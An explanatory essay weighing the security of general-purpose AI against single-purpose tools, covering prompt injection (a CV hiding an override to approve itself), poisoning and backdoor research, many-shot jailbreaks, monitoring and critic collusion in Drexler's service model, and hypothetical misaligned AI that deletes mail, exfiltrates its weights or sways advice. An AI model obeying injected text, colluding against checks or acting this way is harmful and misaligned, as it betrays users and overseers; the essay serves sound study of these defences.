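# General-purpose AI or isolated single-purpose tools: the security arguments on each side

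## What the choice is, and the security terms it turns on

Developers can build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as one system that does many things or as many separate tools that each do one. A *general-purpose system*, such as ChatGPT, lets outside users ask for a large and open-ended range of tasks. A *single-purpose tool* offers its users one task or a few well-specified ones, such as ranking search results or reporting whether a picture shows a weapon. People who work on AI security disagree about which is safer. Some argue that generality gives attackers more ways into a system and more to reach once they are inside. Others answer that a narrow tool can be dangerous on its own, that narrow tools are hard to keep narrow, and that a set of them has general ability once someone connects them.

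The question has no simple answer, partly because its key terms are ambiguous. "Narrow" may describe what a model can do, what a company sells it for, or what it can access, and many products are narrow in one sense and broad in another. "Secure" means little without a specified threat. *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, adds that two systems with similar capabilities can attract different attacks, depending on how they are built and what they connect to.

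### Models, systems and agents

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example of "four score and seven", after which the most likely next word is "years". The model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly the simple units of its network act on one another. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's errors. *Fine-tuning* is a later, much smaller round of training that fits the model to a particular use. For example, training on sample conversations helps turn it into a chatbot. Developers who don't want a model to learn about a subject can leave material on it out of the training data, which is called *data filtering*. Some developers publish the weights.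 Anyone can then run or retrain such an *open-weight model*, and nobody can take it back.

A model is only one part of a working AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, usually by calling software tools. Rescorla describes one that books meetings. The user asks for a meeting with Alice and Bob. The model cannot open a calendar, so it writes structured text naming a tool that checks when people are free. A wrapper program recognises that text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The model then names another tool, which creates the invitation, and reports to the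 user. A developer can extend such an agent without changing the model, just by adding a tool and a description of what it does. An *orchestrator*, which may be a program or a model, splits a task, hands the parts to other systems and combines their results.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

A model is *narrow by ability* if it cannot do much outside its domain. A product is *narrow by purpose* if its maker offers it for one use, regardless of what the model inside it can do. A system is *narrow by access* if it can reach only a few data sources, tools and channels for sending data out.

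An AI system can be narrow in ability, purpose or access while being broad in another of these. A protein-structure model is narrow in ability because it cannot draft a letter, but biologists adapt such models to predict how proteins interact or where small molecules bind, so Bengio and colleagues list them as general-purpose AI. A medical product built on a general language model is narrow only in purpose, since the underlying model could also write poetry or code. An office assistant with access to a company's mail and files is broad in all three respects, but the same model without that access becomes narrow in access. A tool that only summarises mail is narrow in purpose but can read the whole mailbox.

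Purpose is the hardest of the three terms to define. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) ask whether a language model that translates social media posts is being used for social media, translation or predicting the next piece of text. The answer changes how general the same software looks. They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. By that measure, a system with trillions of parameters is still specialised if it offers a single service. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead treats any system that runs on a general-purpose model as general-purpose. The medical product is therefore specialised when classified by the services it offers, but general-purpose when classified by its underlying model.

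Regulators have reason to care about this choice. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI raises legal problems largely absent from task-specific AI, in copyright, defamation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security.

### Ways in, and ways to limit the damage

An *attack surface* is all the points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines them as points on the system's boundary. In a system built on a language model, that boundary includes every text the model reads.

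That makes *prompt injection* possible, an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads as data. David C gives the standard illustration in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the application. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers can now close because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts how the stream continues, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete cure and advises designers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models* (Fritz,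 2025) also traces the weakness to this lack of separation, and notes that companies have given these models a role in applications close to that of an operating system.

*Least privilege* is the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies the rule to users and to processes acting on their behalf, which describes an agent well. David C endorses a strict version for language models, under which a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party would have. While an assistant read a stranger's email, it would lose access to any tool its owner would not let that stranger use.

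Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines complete *isolation* as dividing a system into compartments between which neither information nor control can flow. It distinguishes this from *confinement*, in which a borrowed program may see the data but cannot release it. Complete isolation is the extreme case of narrowness by access, and few useful products come near it, because a tool has to receive input and deliver output.

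*Composition* means connecting systems so that one uses another's output. A property *composes* if the whole has it whenever every part does. For example, being lead-free composes, because a machine made entirely of lead-free parts is lead-free. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves, using only three capabilities, that safety need not compose. Suppose one agent can read confidential files but cannot send anything, and another can send messages but cannot read the files. Leaking a file requires both capabilities, so neither agent can do it alone, but the pair can. If every capability instead depended on just one earlier capability, one of the agents could reach alone anything the two could reach together, and checking each agent separately would be enough.

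The proof shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) offers some evidence from eight pairings of protocols, the agreed message formats that agents use to communicate with tools and with one another. The researchers wrote 43 security requirements for the paired protocols, and an automatic checker found violations of 30. Because the checker tested formal models, the figure measures what the designs allow, not how many running systems have failed. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes one route to failure, in which a server passes on whatever a second server supplies, and the user's program trusts the first server but cannot check the second. RAND's guide attributes most real-world failures to orchestration and the "glue code" between components, but gives no count.

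### Three threats

A mail agent can go wrong in different ways. An outsider may attack it, for example by sending a message with hidden text that makes the agent forward the whole mailbox. Its own user may misuse it, for example to write thousands of fraudulent letters. The agent may also misbehave with no malicious person involved. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee working on AI safety whose agent tried to delete all her messages.

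*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for very capable future systems, sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the defences differ. It calls a system *misaligned* if the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and calls it a mistake if the system does not know its output will cause harm. The paper proposes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted people, among other defences against malicious users. For a misaligned system, it borrows from computer security and proposes treating the AI as an untrusted insider, controlling its access and monitoring its actions.

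A defence against one threat can be useless against another. If the mail agent cannot send anything outside the company, an injected instruction or a malfunction does less harm. But that restriction does not hinder a user who wants directions for making a weapon, because the harm lies in the answer on the screen. Data filtering does address this threat, since a model that never learned the relevant chemistry cannot teach it, but the filtered model may still forward a mailbox in response to a hidden instruction. Vetting users does not stop the doctored CV, which reaches the model through an honest recruiter.

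Sometimes a defence against one threat makes another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. The more reliably such a system pursues its operators' goals, the less likely it is to act against them, but the more it can do for a malicious operator. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. Misalignment and misuse can also occur together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company.

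### Transparency and scalability

The choice between the two designs also involves *transparency*, which is whether outsiders can see and check what a system does. Bengio and colleagues distinguish algorithmic transparency, or how far people can know the factors behind an output, from institutional transparency, or what the developer discloses. A single-purpose tool is easier to test, since someone can write down what it should do and compare that with what it does. But its internal workings may be as obscure as any chatbot's, and when a company runs the model on its own machines, customers have to take its behaviour largely on trust. Splitting the work among many agents creates records of what passed between them but can also make it unclear who is responsible for the result. Joint guidance on agents from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five other national agencies lists "accountability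 gaps" among the new risks, along with privilege escalation, in which a component gains more access than it should have.

*Scalability* is whether a design remains capable and affordable as tasks grow harder and more numerous. El-Mhamdi and colleagues set out a statistical argument for general training before criticising it. Under Stein's paradox, someone estimating three or more separate quantities can lower the expected total squared error by estimating them jointly, even if the quantities are unrelated. The result does not account for computing costs, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that it also assumes data that are safe to learn from. Cost does not clearly favour either side. Building a leading general-purpose system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, but fine-tuning one for a new use is much cheaper, so companies have a strong reason to make single-purpose products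 out of general models. Small models can run on a laptop, but people also have to test, maintain and connect a collection of separate tools.

### The two arguments

The argument for isolated single-purpose tools draws most of its premises from El-Mhamdi and colleagues:

1. The more tasks outsiders can ask of a system, and the larger the inputs it accepts, the larger its attack surface.
2. A system that does many things needs access to many data sources and tools, so one successful attack can reach all of them.
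3. A tool with one well-specified task can run with least privilege, and people can test it separately against its specification.
4. Therefore separate tools, each with access only to what it needs, give attackers fewer ways in and less to reach than one general system doing the same work.

The opposing argument runs as follows:

1. A tool that does only one thing is dangerous if that one thing is dangerous.
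2. Narrowness is hard to maintain, because many single-purpose products contain general models and because further training can add abilities that the developer left out.
3. Much useful work crosses the boundaries between tasks, so people will connect narrow tools, and the connected tools can do things that none of them could do alone.
4. Security does not reliably compose, and each connection adds to the attack surface.
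5. Therefore dividing AI into single-purpose tools does not by itself make it secure, and may move the danger into the connections, where tests of the separate tools will miss it.

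## The security case for specialised systems

El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply their case for specialisation to "non-human entities", which include companies, other organisations and software. They accept that overspecialised work harms people, through boredom and loss of purpose, but think it does not harm algorithms in these ways. They also object that the EU's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones. Their case concerns only the services a system offers to outsiders. They allow that a system may be more self-sufficient if it does many things for itself, but others may still be worse off depending on it.

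### Counting the tasks on offer

They measure generality by the number of tasks outsiders can request, and reject the AI Act's approach of classifying systems by purpose. If a translation model counts as general-purpose because it serves "social media", they argue, then encryption software must be more general still, because it has far more uses. Generality could also be measured by revenue. A leaked document showed that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately tied artificial general intelligence to revenues of hundreds of billions of dollars. By that standard, the investment firm BlackRock's trading system, Aladdin, would be more general than any language model.

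In practice, El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest counting the functions in a system's programming interface, which is the list of requests that other software can send it. They concede that this is not fully rigorous, because some functions are broader than others. This is a bigger problem than they suggest, because a language model may have a single function, which continues whatever text it receives, and a user can ask for a translation, a program or a poem through it. Counting functions would class the model as specialised, but their argument depends on counting tasks, which would class it as general.

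### More parameters and privacy

A model's *parameters* are the numbers it learns in training, mostly its weights. El-Mhamdi and colleagues claim that more parameters make a model more vulnerable, and they begin with privacy. Large models memorise some of their training data, which may include private messages or medical details. The leading protection is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's data can change the trained model. Let A be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

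Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Small values of ε and δ mean strong protection, because an observer of the finished model can hardly tell whether a particular person's data went into it.

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method of training with differential privacy. At each step the algorithm calculates how each training example would adjust the parameters, shortens any adjustment above a fixed length, averages the results and adds random noise to every parameter. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, but the averaged adjustment can never exceed the fixed length. If the noise on each parameter stays the same, the total noise is therefore ten times longer, relative to the largest possible averaged adjustment, for a model with 100 million parameters than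 for one with one million.

There is good evidence for this trade-off. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) adapts a theorem about private averaging. For some data, any private method must have an expected squared error of at least about dΔ²/N², ignoring logarithms and the privacy settings, where d is the number of parameters, N is the number of people and Δ is the largest contribution one person can make. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that training a large model is unlikely to be easier than averaging, since training repeatedly averages people's contributions. McKenna and colleagues measured the effect of differential privacy on language models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. For a given amount of computation, the best model was typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without.

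Private general models are possible despite this trade-off. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a general language model with one billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from start to finish. It was the largest open-weight model trained this way at the time, though GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020.

A single-purpose product may still repeat data memorised by the general model it was built on. A company can take an ordinary general model and apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning it for one job. As El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues point out, this protects only the data used in fine-tuning.

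### More parameters and poisoned data

In a *poisoning* attack, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data. The leading defences remove outliers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this works badly in models with many parameters, because legitimate examples are so scattered that a harmful one does not stand out.

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves that models with more parameters can be easier to poison, at least for linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest statistical models. With D parameters, a random honest example pulls the model almost at right angles to the correct direction, so only about 1/√D of its pull helps. A poisoner can aim every false example straight at a chosen target. P poisoned examples may therefore overwhelm H honest ones once P√D is much larger than H.

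The theorem applies to models with at least 169H²/P² parameters, where H and P are the numbers of honest and poisoned examples. Under some conditions on the honest data, poisoners can then make training stay at any model they choose if it ever reaches that model, despite either of two standard defences. With one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Hoang also ran small experiments with other defences. In one experiment, two poisoned examples among 5,002 seriously damaged a linear regression. But the theorem does not cover neural networks, and Hoang offers only informal reasons to expect something similar there.

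In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using poisoned documents to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. The trigger made the models produce gibberish. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest.

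This supports the claim about parameters only in part. Poisoning the larger models did not take fewer documents. But 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, and an attacker has more places to plant them when a developer collects more of the web. Under Hoang's formula, when honest data grow in step with parameters, as they did here, the number of poisoned examples rises with the square root of model size, so the largest model should have needed nearly five times as many as the smallest instead of the same number. But the attacks differ, since Hoang's poisoner takes over a whole model despite a defence, whereas Souly and colleagues planted one behaviour in models trained in the ordinary way.

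Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they used fine-tuning to make a model obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. A small, single-purpose model therefore seems to get little protection from its size, though a model of any size is safer if outsiders cannot write its training data. It is unclear how many of these backdoors would survive in a finished product, because the researchers did not put their poisoned models through realistic safety training, and further training on clean text weakened a backdoor in one of their experiments.

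### Longer inputs

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a longer maximum input gives attackers more opportunity to jailbreak a model, because they can exploit the same flexibility that lets users adapt it to new tasks through the prompt. They cite research on "many-shot" jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

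The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on input length rather than the number of tasks. A tool that only summarises contracts needs long inputs, while a general chatbot could be limited to short ones. The designer of a specialised tool does have a reason to set a limit, because they know roughly how long a CV or a support ticket should be. Even a strict limit would not stop every attack, since a hidden instruction in a CV may take up a single line.

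### Mixed data

The claim most closely tied to generality is that variety in the training data makes sensitive and malicious material harder to find. A general-purpose model learns from many kinds of text, usually collected from the web, so legitimate data follow no single pattern.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove a simple version for averages. Suppose 100 people each report a number between −1 and 1, and ten of them may be lying. Ninety report −1 and ten report 1. If the ten who reported 1 are the liars, the honest average is −1. But if the liars are ten of the ninety, the honest reports are eighty of −1 and ten of 1, which average about −0.78. The reports are identical in both cases, so no method can tell them apart, and any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.11 in one of them. If honest people were known to agree closely, the second case could not arise. Consistent with this,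 earlier work they review shows that learning can withstand poisoning when most contributors are honest and each supplies enough data of the same kind.

With one malicious user in a thousand and a trillion parameters, they calculate that the squared distance between the estimate and the honest average cannot be guaranteed to fall below a million. Spread evenly, that is a squared error of one millionth per parameter. An attacker might concentrate the error where it does harm, but the total alone does not show that the model would behave badly.

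### Large is not the same as general

A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos to show each user, is specialised by the measure of El-Mhamdi and colleagues. Yet it may be larger than any chatbot, since software called Persia can train recommenders with up to 100 trillion parameters. It also has to learn from varied users, some of them fake, because there is no cleaner source of data on what people like. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues explicitly count recommenders among the systems they consider insecure.

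So the theorems about parameters apply to large models whether or not they are general, and the theorem about mixed data applies to some specialised models too. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine link size to generality because developers currently get general ability by training large models on huge web crawls. Specialisation helps on these points only when the narrower task lets a developer use a smaller model or cleaner data. Image classification may be such a task, because people mostly agree on what a picture shows and larger models do not seem to be much more accurate.

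### Separate modules

Their other security argument comes from engineering and does not depend on model size. *Modularisation* means dividing a complex system into components with defined inputs and outputs. *Separation of concerns* means giving each component one part of the problem, so that programmers can change it without having to understand the rest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues see three security benefits in this:

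- Engineers can test a module separately, and sometimes prove it correct. Their example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint. It does one thing, researchers have studied it for years, and much of modern software relies on it.
- Engineers can replace a faulty module, or run several versions of it from different makers. The AT Protocol, a design for social networks, splits a network into storage, message collection, labelling, feeds and apps, which different organisations can run.
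- Engineers can give each module least privilege. A model that is answering requests should receive its input and the hardware it needs, and have no access to the internet, files, webcam or keyboard. If someone hacks it, the damage stops at what it could reach.

They also point to a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. They argue that the company's cloud services are so closely connected that an intrusion into one may endanger customers who use only some of the others.

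This part of the case rests on decades of practice in ordinary software, but the paper reports no experiment comparing a modular AI system with a general one. The analogy with SHA-256 is also weaker than it looks, because SHA-256's designers specified the exact output for every input, which nobody can do for a language model. Least privilege applies better to AI, but it does not require a specialised model. A company can run the most general model available in a locked-down environment with access to nothing but its input.

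El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that a module with few privileges can still be dangerous if the next module trusts its output. Their example is a language model whose replies are emailed unchecked, which an attacker can use to spread a worm between mailboxes. They think specialised modules make such risks easier to reason about, but they don't claim that the modules remove them.

### Stein's paradox

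The best argument against specialised systems is Stein's paradox, the advantage of estimating several quantities jointly. Suppose someone measures k separate quantities once each. The measurements X₁, …, X_k are independent, and each is normally distributed (a bell curve) around its true value θᵢ with variance 1. The natural estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, which has an expected squared error of 1, so the total for all k is k.

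When k is at least 3, another method always has a lower total. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, set out the version that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. Choose any guesses μᵢ in advance, add up the squared distances S = Σ(Xᵢ − μᵢ)², and estimate each quantity as

μᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(Xᵢ − μᵢ).

This usually pulls each measurement towards its guess, by a fraction that depends on all the measurements together. Whatever the true values are, the total expected squared error is at most

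k − (k − 2)² / (k − 2 + Σ(θᵢ − μᵢ)²),

which is always less than k.

If ten quantities all have a true value of zero, and the guess for each is also zero, separate estimates have a total expected error of 10, while pooled estimates have a total of 10 − 64/8 = 2. If the squares of the measurements add up to 10, the pooling rule multiplies every measurement by 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, so a measurement of 1.5 becomes an estimate of 0.3.

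The quantities can be unrelated. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, repeat an example that combines baseball players' batting averages with the share of foreign cars in Chicago. The gain shrinks when the true values are far from the guesses. If the squared distances in the earlier numerical example added up to 1,000 instead of zero, the formula would guarantee a reduction of only about 0.06 out of 10.

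Pooling also reduces the total error without improving every estimate. Efron and Morris note that with k quantities, the expected error for a single one can be as much as k/4 times what it would be without pooling, or 2.5 times with ten quantities. They used the first 45 at-bats of each of 18 baseball players in 1970 to predict the player's average for the rest of the season, pulling the estimates towards the group's average. Pooling cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale that gave the measurements roughly equal variance. It made the predictions worse for three players, including Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter who batted .400 in his first 45 at-bats and .346 afterwards. The pooled prediction for him was .290.

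El-Mhamdi and colleagues overstate the result. They write as though a pooled estimator beats any set of separate ones, whatever the true values are. It does beat the natural separate estimates whatever the true values are, but it doesn't beat every alternative. Someone who ignores the data and always answers zero makes no error when the true values are zero, and no other method can match that. The theorem also doesn't prove that one neural network trained on everything will outperform separate networks. It does suggest that data on one task can plausibly help with others, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues use it this way to explain the success of general training.

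A system with a lower total error across many tasks can still be worse at the one task a buyer needs. A hospital that wants to read X-rays gains nothing from a lower total error across X-rays, poems and tax advice if the X-ray readings get worse.

### Testing their reply

The objection of El-Mhamdi and colleagues about the amount of computation does not apply in Stein's own setting, where pooling takes one sum and a few multiplications. It is stronger for neural networks, but there the comparison depends on whether a company would otherwise train many models from scratch or fine-tune an existing one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also observe that scientists organise themselves into specialised communities. This may be because one person can learn only so much in a lifetime, and elsewhere in the paper they warn against applying lessons about human workers to machines.

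Supporters of specialised systems put more weight on the objection that pooling data is unsafe. Pooling can link facts about a person that were harmless separately, and it lets someone who poisons one dataset influence results across all of them. Both dangers are real, but neither is always a reason to keep data separate.

Pooling adds contributors as well as parameters, and both affect how much error privacy requires. In the theorem about private averaging, the minimum error is proportional to dΔ²/N², where d is the number of parameters, N is the number of contributors and Δ is the limit on each person's contribution. If a developer splits a model into two, each with half the parameters and half the contributors, the minimum error for each roughly doubles, with Δ unchanged. A specialised tool with few contributors may therefore have to accept more error for the same privacy. It has an advantage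 if it needs far fewer parameters but can still draw on many people.

Poisoning is fairly harmless in the worked example. If an attacker replaces one of the ten measurements with 100, S exceeds 10,000 and the multiplier rises to about 0.999. The other nine estimates lose the benefit of pooling, but they are almost exactly what they would have been separately. Models with shared parameters lack this safeguard. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of recommenders that learn about each user from similar users, which has let fake accounts influence what billions of people see. Their reply is therefore stronger against large learned models than against Stein's theorem.

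A further difficulty, which they do not discuss, is that Stein's paradox is about how to learn, while their definition of generality is about what to offer. A company could train one model on everything and then sell ten products, each performing one task. By their measure each product would be specialised, yet it could still benefit from pooled data and would keep the weaknesses that come from size and mixed data. The arguments about training and modules thus support different kinds of narrowness, and a developer can adopt one without the other.

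### Tasks that resist specification

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tie the value of specialisation closely to *specification*, a precise statement of what a module should do. They concede that many important tasks, including content recommendation, translation and drafting email, are extremely hard to specify. One reason is that a full specification would be a program that checks whether another program does the task correctly, and for many tasks they expect such a checker to need more than a million lines of code. The other reason is that people disagree, for example about which posts a moderator should remove.

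They propose specifying who decides and how, much as constitutions set out how to make and change the law without listing the correct punishment for every crime. They cite WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, recipients, volunteers and a charity's staff had a say in how software allocated donated food. They also mention cryptographic methods that could let a company prove that it trained a model only on lawfully obtained data, without revealing that data. Such a proof would not show whether the model's answers are good.

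This weakens the claim that people can test each tool against its specification. Many of the jobs people want language models for are hard to specify, and a fair procedure for choosing a tool's goals will not reveal that someone has planted a backdoor in it. The case for least privilege is much less affected. Nobody can define a good email exactly, but a company can still decide that a tool that drafts emails may read only one conversation and may not send what it writes.

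## General intelligence as a collection of services

A set of specialised systems can have general ability even if none of its members does. Drexler (2019) based an account of advanced AI on this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In the earlier book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had worried mainly about a single AI agent that improves itself until it far surpasses people, then pursues its own goal at their expense. Drexler agreed that such an agent was possible and dangerous, but he thought nobody needed to build one to get its benefits, because an expanding collection of services could supply the same abilities. He called this *Comprehensive AI Services*, or CAIS.

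### Services that build services

A *service* here is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translation is the standard example. The system receives a text, returns a translation, and is then finished. Drexler's services have a narrow purpose and often limited access, but they can have broad abilities. A good translator needs to know something about chemistry, history and sport, and Drexler sees no danger in that as long as the system only translates.

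Building AI is also a set of tasks: working out what a customer wants, proposing a design, training a model, testing it, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. By 2019, programs could search for better network structures and training algorithms within limits that people set. Drexler reasons that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these development tasks too. AI would then speed up AI research without any system having to rewrite itself, because the system that builds a translator, for example, is separate from the translator.

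The collection gets its generality from these development services, which build a new service when a customer asks for something that no existing one does. Drexler intends "comprehensive" to cover as much as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

He also sketches how a program might find the right service for a request. It could turn a description of the task into a list of numbers, which act as coordinates, and do the same for every service. Training would arrange the coordinates so that each task lies close to the services that perform it well. A common measure of closeness between two such lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

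cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

This measure of similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for most random pairs. Online shops already used searches of this kind, and one method could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million items in milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the request would go to a system that trains a new model for the task. If that fails, it would go to slower and more expensive systems that do AI research.

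Drexler also expects the design to scale well. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so separate systems can learn them at the same time, as different people do in a company.

He therefore agrees with critics of narrow tools that connected tools can do what none of them could do alone, and his design connects them for that reason. His case for safety rests instead on the limits that developers can put on each part and on the ways they can test, watch and compare the parts.

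### Bounded tasks

An agent told to make as much money as possible, with no end date, has reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire computers and influence, because these would help it make more. A system given a translation job that ends within seconds has no such reasons, and Drexler argues that this is true however intelligent the system is.

Drexler also thinks that stronger *optimisation* can make a system safer, provided that its task has limits in space, time and scope and that its score includes a penalty for computing use and side effects. Optimisation is the process of adjusting a system to raise its score on some measure, and writers on AI risk often assume that more of it makes a system more dangerous. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers left out everything that would slow it down. Drexler expected efficient AI systems to be similarly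 specialised, so a translation system would never be able to plan a vehicle's route, because the extra ability would waste computing power.

The developer has to choose the limits and the penalties. Drexler acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could apply the same methods to an unlimited goal.

### Testing and watching the parts

A released AI system can be fixed software that does not learn while in use. Its developer can collect experience from many copies, train a new version centrally, and test it before release. Like El-Mhamdi and colleagues, Drexler wants engineers to test components separately. His example is a model that predicts what people would approve of. If this model is a separate component, testers need not worry that its predictions are skewed to serve a larger agent's goals.

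He argues that people can learn a lot about a component from what data it learned from, how large it is, what it receives and what it can connect to, though he does not expect them to understand the inner workings of its neural network. A component can't pass on information it never had and could not infer, however its network encodes information. For example, nobody could deduce an encyclopedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

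A monitor can also check the requests that components send one another. A system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food. If it called on a service for making nerve poisons, a monitor could flag the request without anyone understanding how either network works.

Monitoring which services a system calls would catch one that strays far from its task. It works less well when harmful and legitimate actions use the same services. An assistant that emails a confidential file to a stranger calls the same mail service as one that emails a lunch menu, so the monitor would have to examine the contents and the recipient.

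### Systems that check one another

Engineers often ask for rival proposals and independent reviews. Drexler wants to use AI systems the same way, with some proposing rival answers and others looking for flaws in them, including on problems too hard for people to check unaided.

The systems might collude, with the critics staying silent about a deceptive answer. According to Drexler, collusion is easiest when the participants are few, have similar histories and objectives, interact repeatedly, can see what the others did, and can succeed despite a few defectors. A designer can reverse each of these conditions, so that one honest critic could be enough to expose a deception. The designer would use many systems with different training and opposed objectives, give each one only the information its job requires, and clear its memory between problems.

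This depends heavily on variety among the critics, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of ten critics has an even chance of noticing a certain flaw. If their failures are independent, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). But if there is a 10% chance that they all share a blind spot for it, they will all miss it at least 10% of the time, and adding more critics of the same kind will hardly help.

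Drexler also considers systems so intelligent that they infer one another's existence and cooperate without communicating. He argues that they would also infer that some of the others have different knowledge and opposing roles, which makes collusion risky. He offers no experiment to support this. He adds that developers have a practical reason to create these differences anyway, because rival proposals and varied critics also produce better answers.

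### Designing a product

Drexler works through the example of engineering design. Suppose a company wants a lighter wheelchair. Under his scheme, the work might go as follows:

1. A conversational service discusses the request, using sketches and earlier designs as well as words, and writes an informal description. A person can correct it.
2. Another service turns the description into a technical specification, with figures for weight, strength and price. An engineer can change or reject these before design work begins.
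3. Design services generate possible frames, simulate them and score them against the specification, again and again. Nobody can follow every attempt, but the company can limit the computing time, inspect the scores and stop the process.
4. Critics look for flaws in the best designs, and the company receives several options with their expected costs, benefits and risks. A person chooses one or rejects them all.
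5. After the wheelchair goes on sale, other services monitor it for failures. The company can withdraw it, and what it learns feeds into later designs.

Upgrades to the design services come from a separate development process, so the company can also refuse a new version until it passes testing.

Drexler thinks most of this oversight doesn't slow the work down, because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them. He adds that in automated AI research, where speed matters more, people may cause delays if they take part in each step, but they can set objectives and monitor results from outside the fast cycle of experiments.

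The choice in step 4 depends on honest advice. Let p be the probability that the company accepts a proposal, V the expected value of the result if it accepts, and W the expected value if it declines. The overall expected value is

pV + (1 − p)W.

If developers train an adviser to maximise this total, and V is greater than W, the adviser can raise its score by making acceptance more likely, for example by playing down the risks. Drexler proposes training it to maximise V alone, so that persuasion would not raise its score. He concedes that competition may still favour advisers that tell customers what they like to hear.

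These checkpoints also do little against false information that enters early. If a supplier's data sheet overstates the strength of an alloy, the specification and the simulations may both rely on the wrong figure. The frame might then break even though every service did its job correctly. A critic could catch the error only if it had another source for the figure.

Drexler accepts that the scheme would leave some of the dangers of AI in place. Criminals could use its services, companies could use them to make addictive products, and a combination of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. People could also use the services to build the self-improving agents he wants to avoid, and he thinks someone probably will unless others prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have highly capable security services to help contain those agents. His argument is therefore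 mostly about misalignment, and the scheme offers less protection against misuse.

### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times before publishing his critique, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He accepts that AI services may replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman general system. But he sees a dilemma in relying on them for safety, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

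On weak services, Ngo argues that many complex tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and kept revising it, and he can't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He accepts that an AI system might well develop internal modules, but he expects freely learned designs to outperform those whose parts people can specify or understand. He also notes that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need similar abilities, it may be more efficient to combine them in one system.

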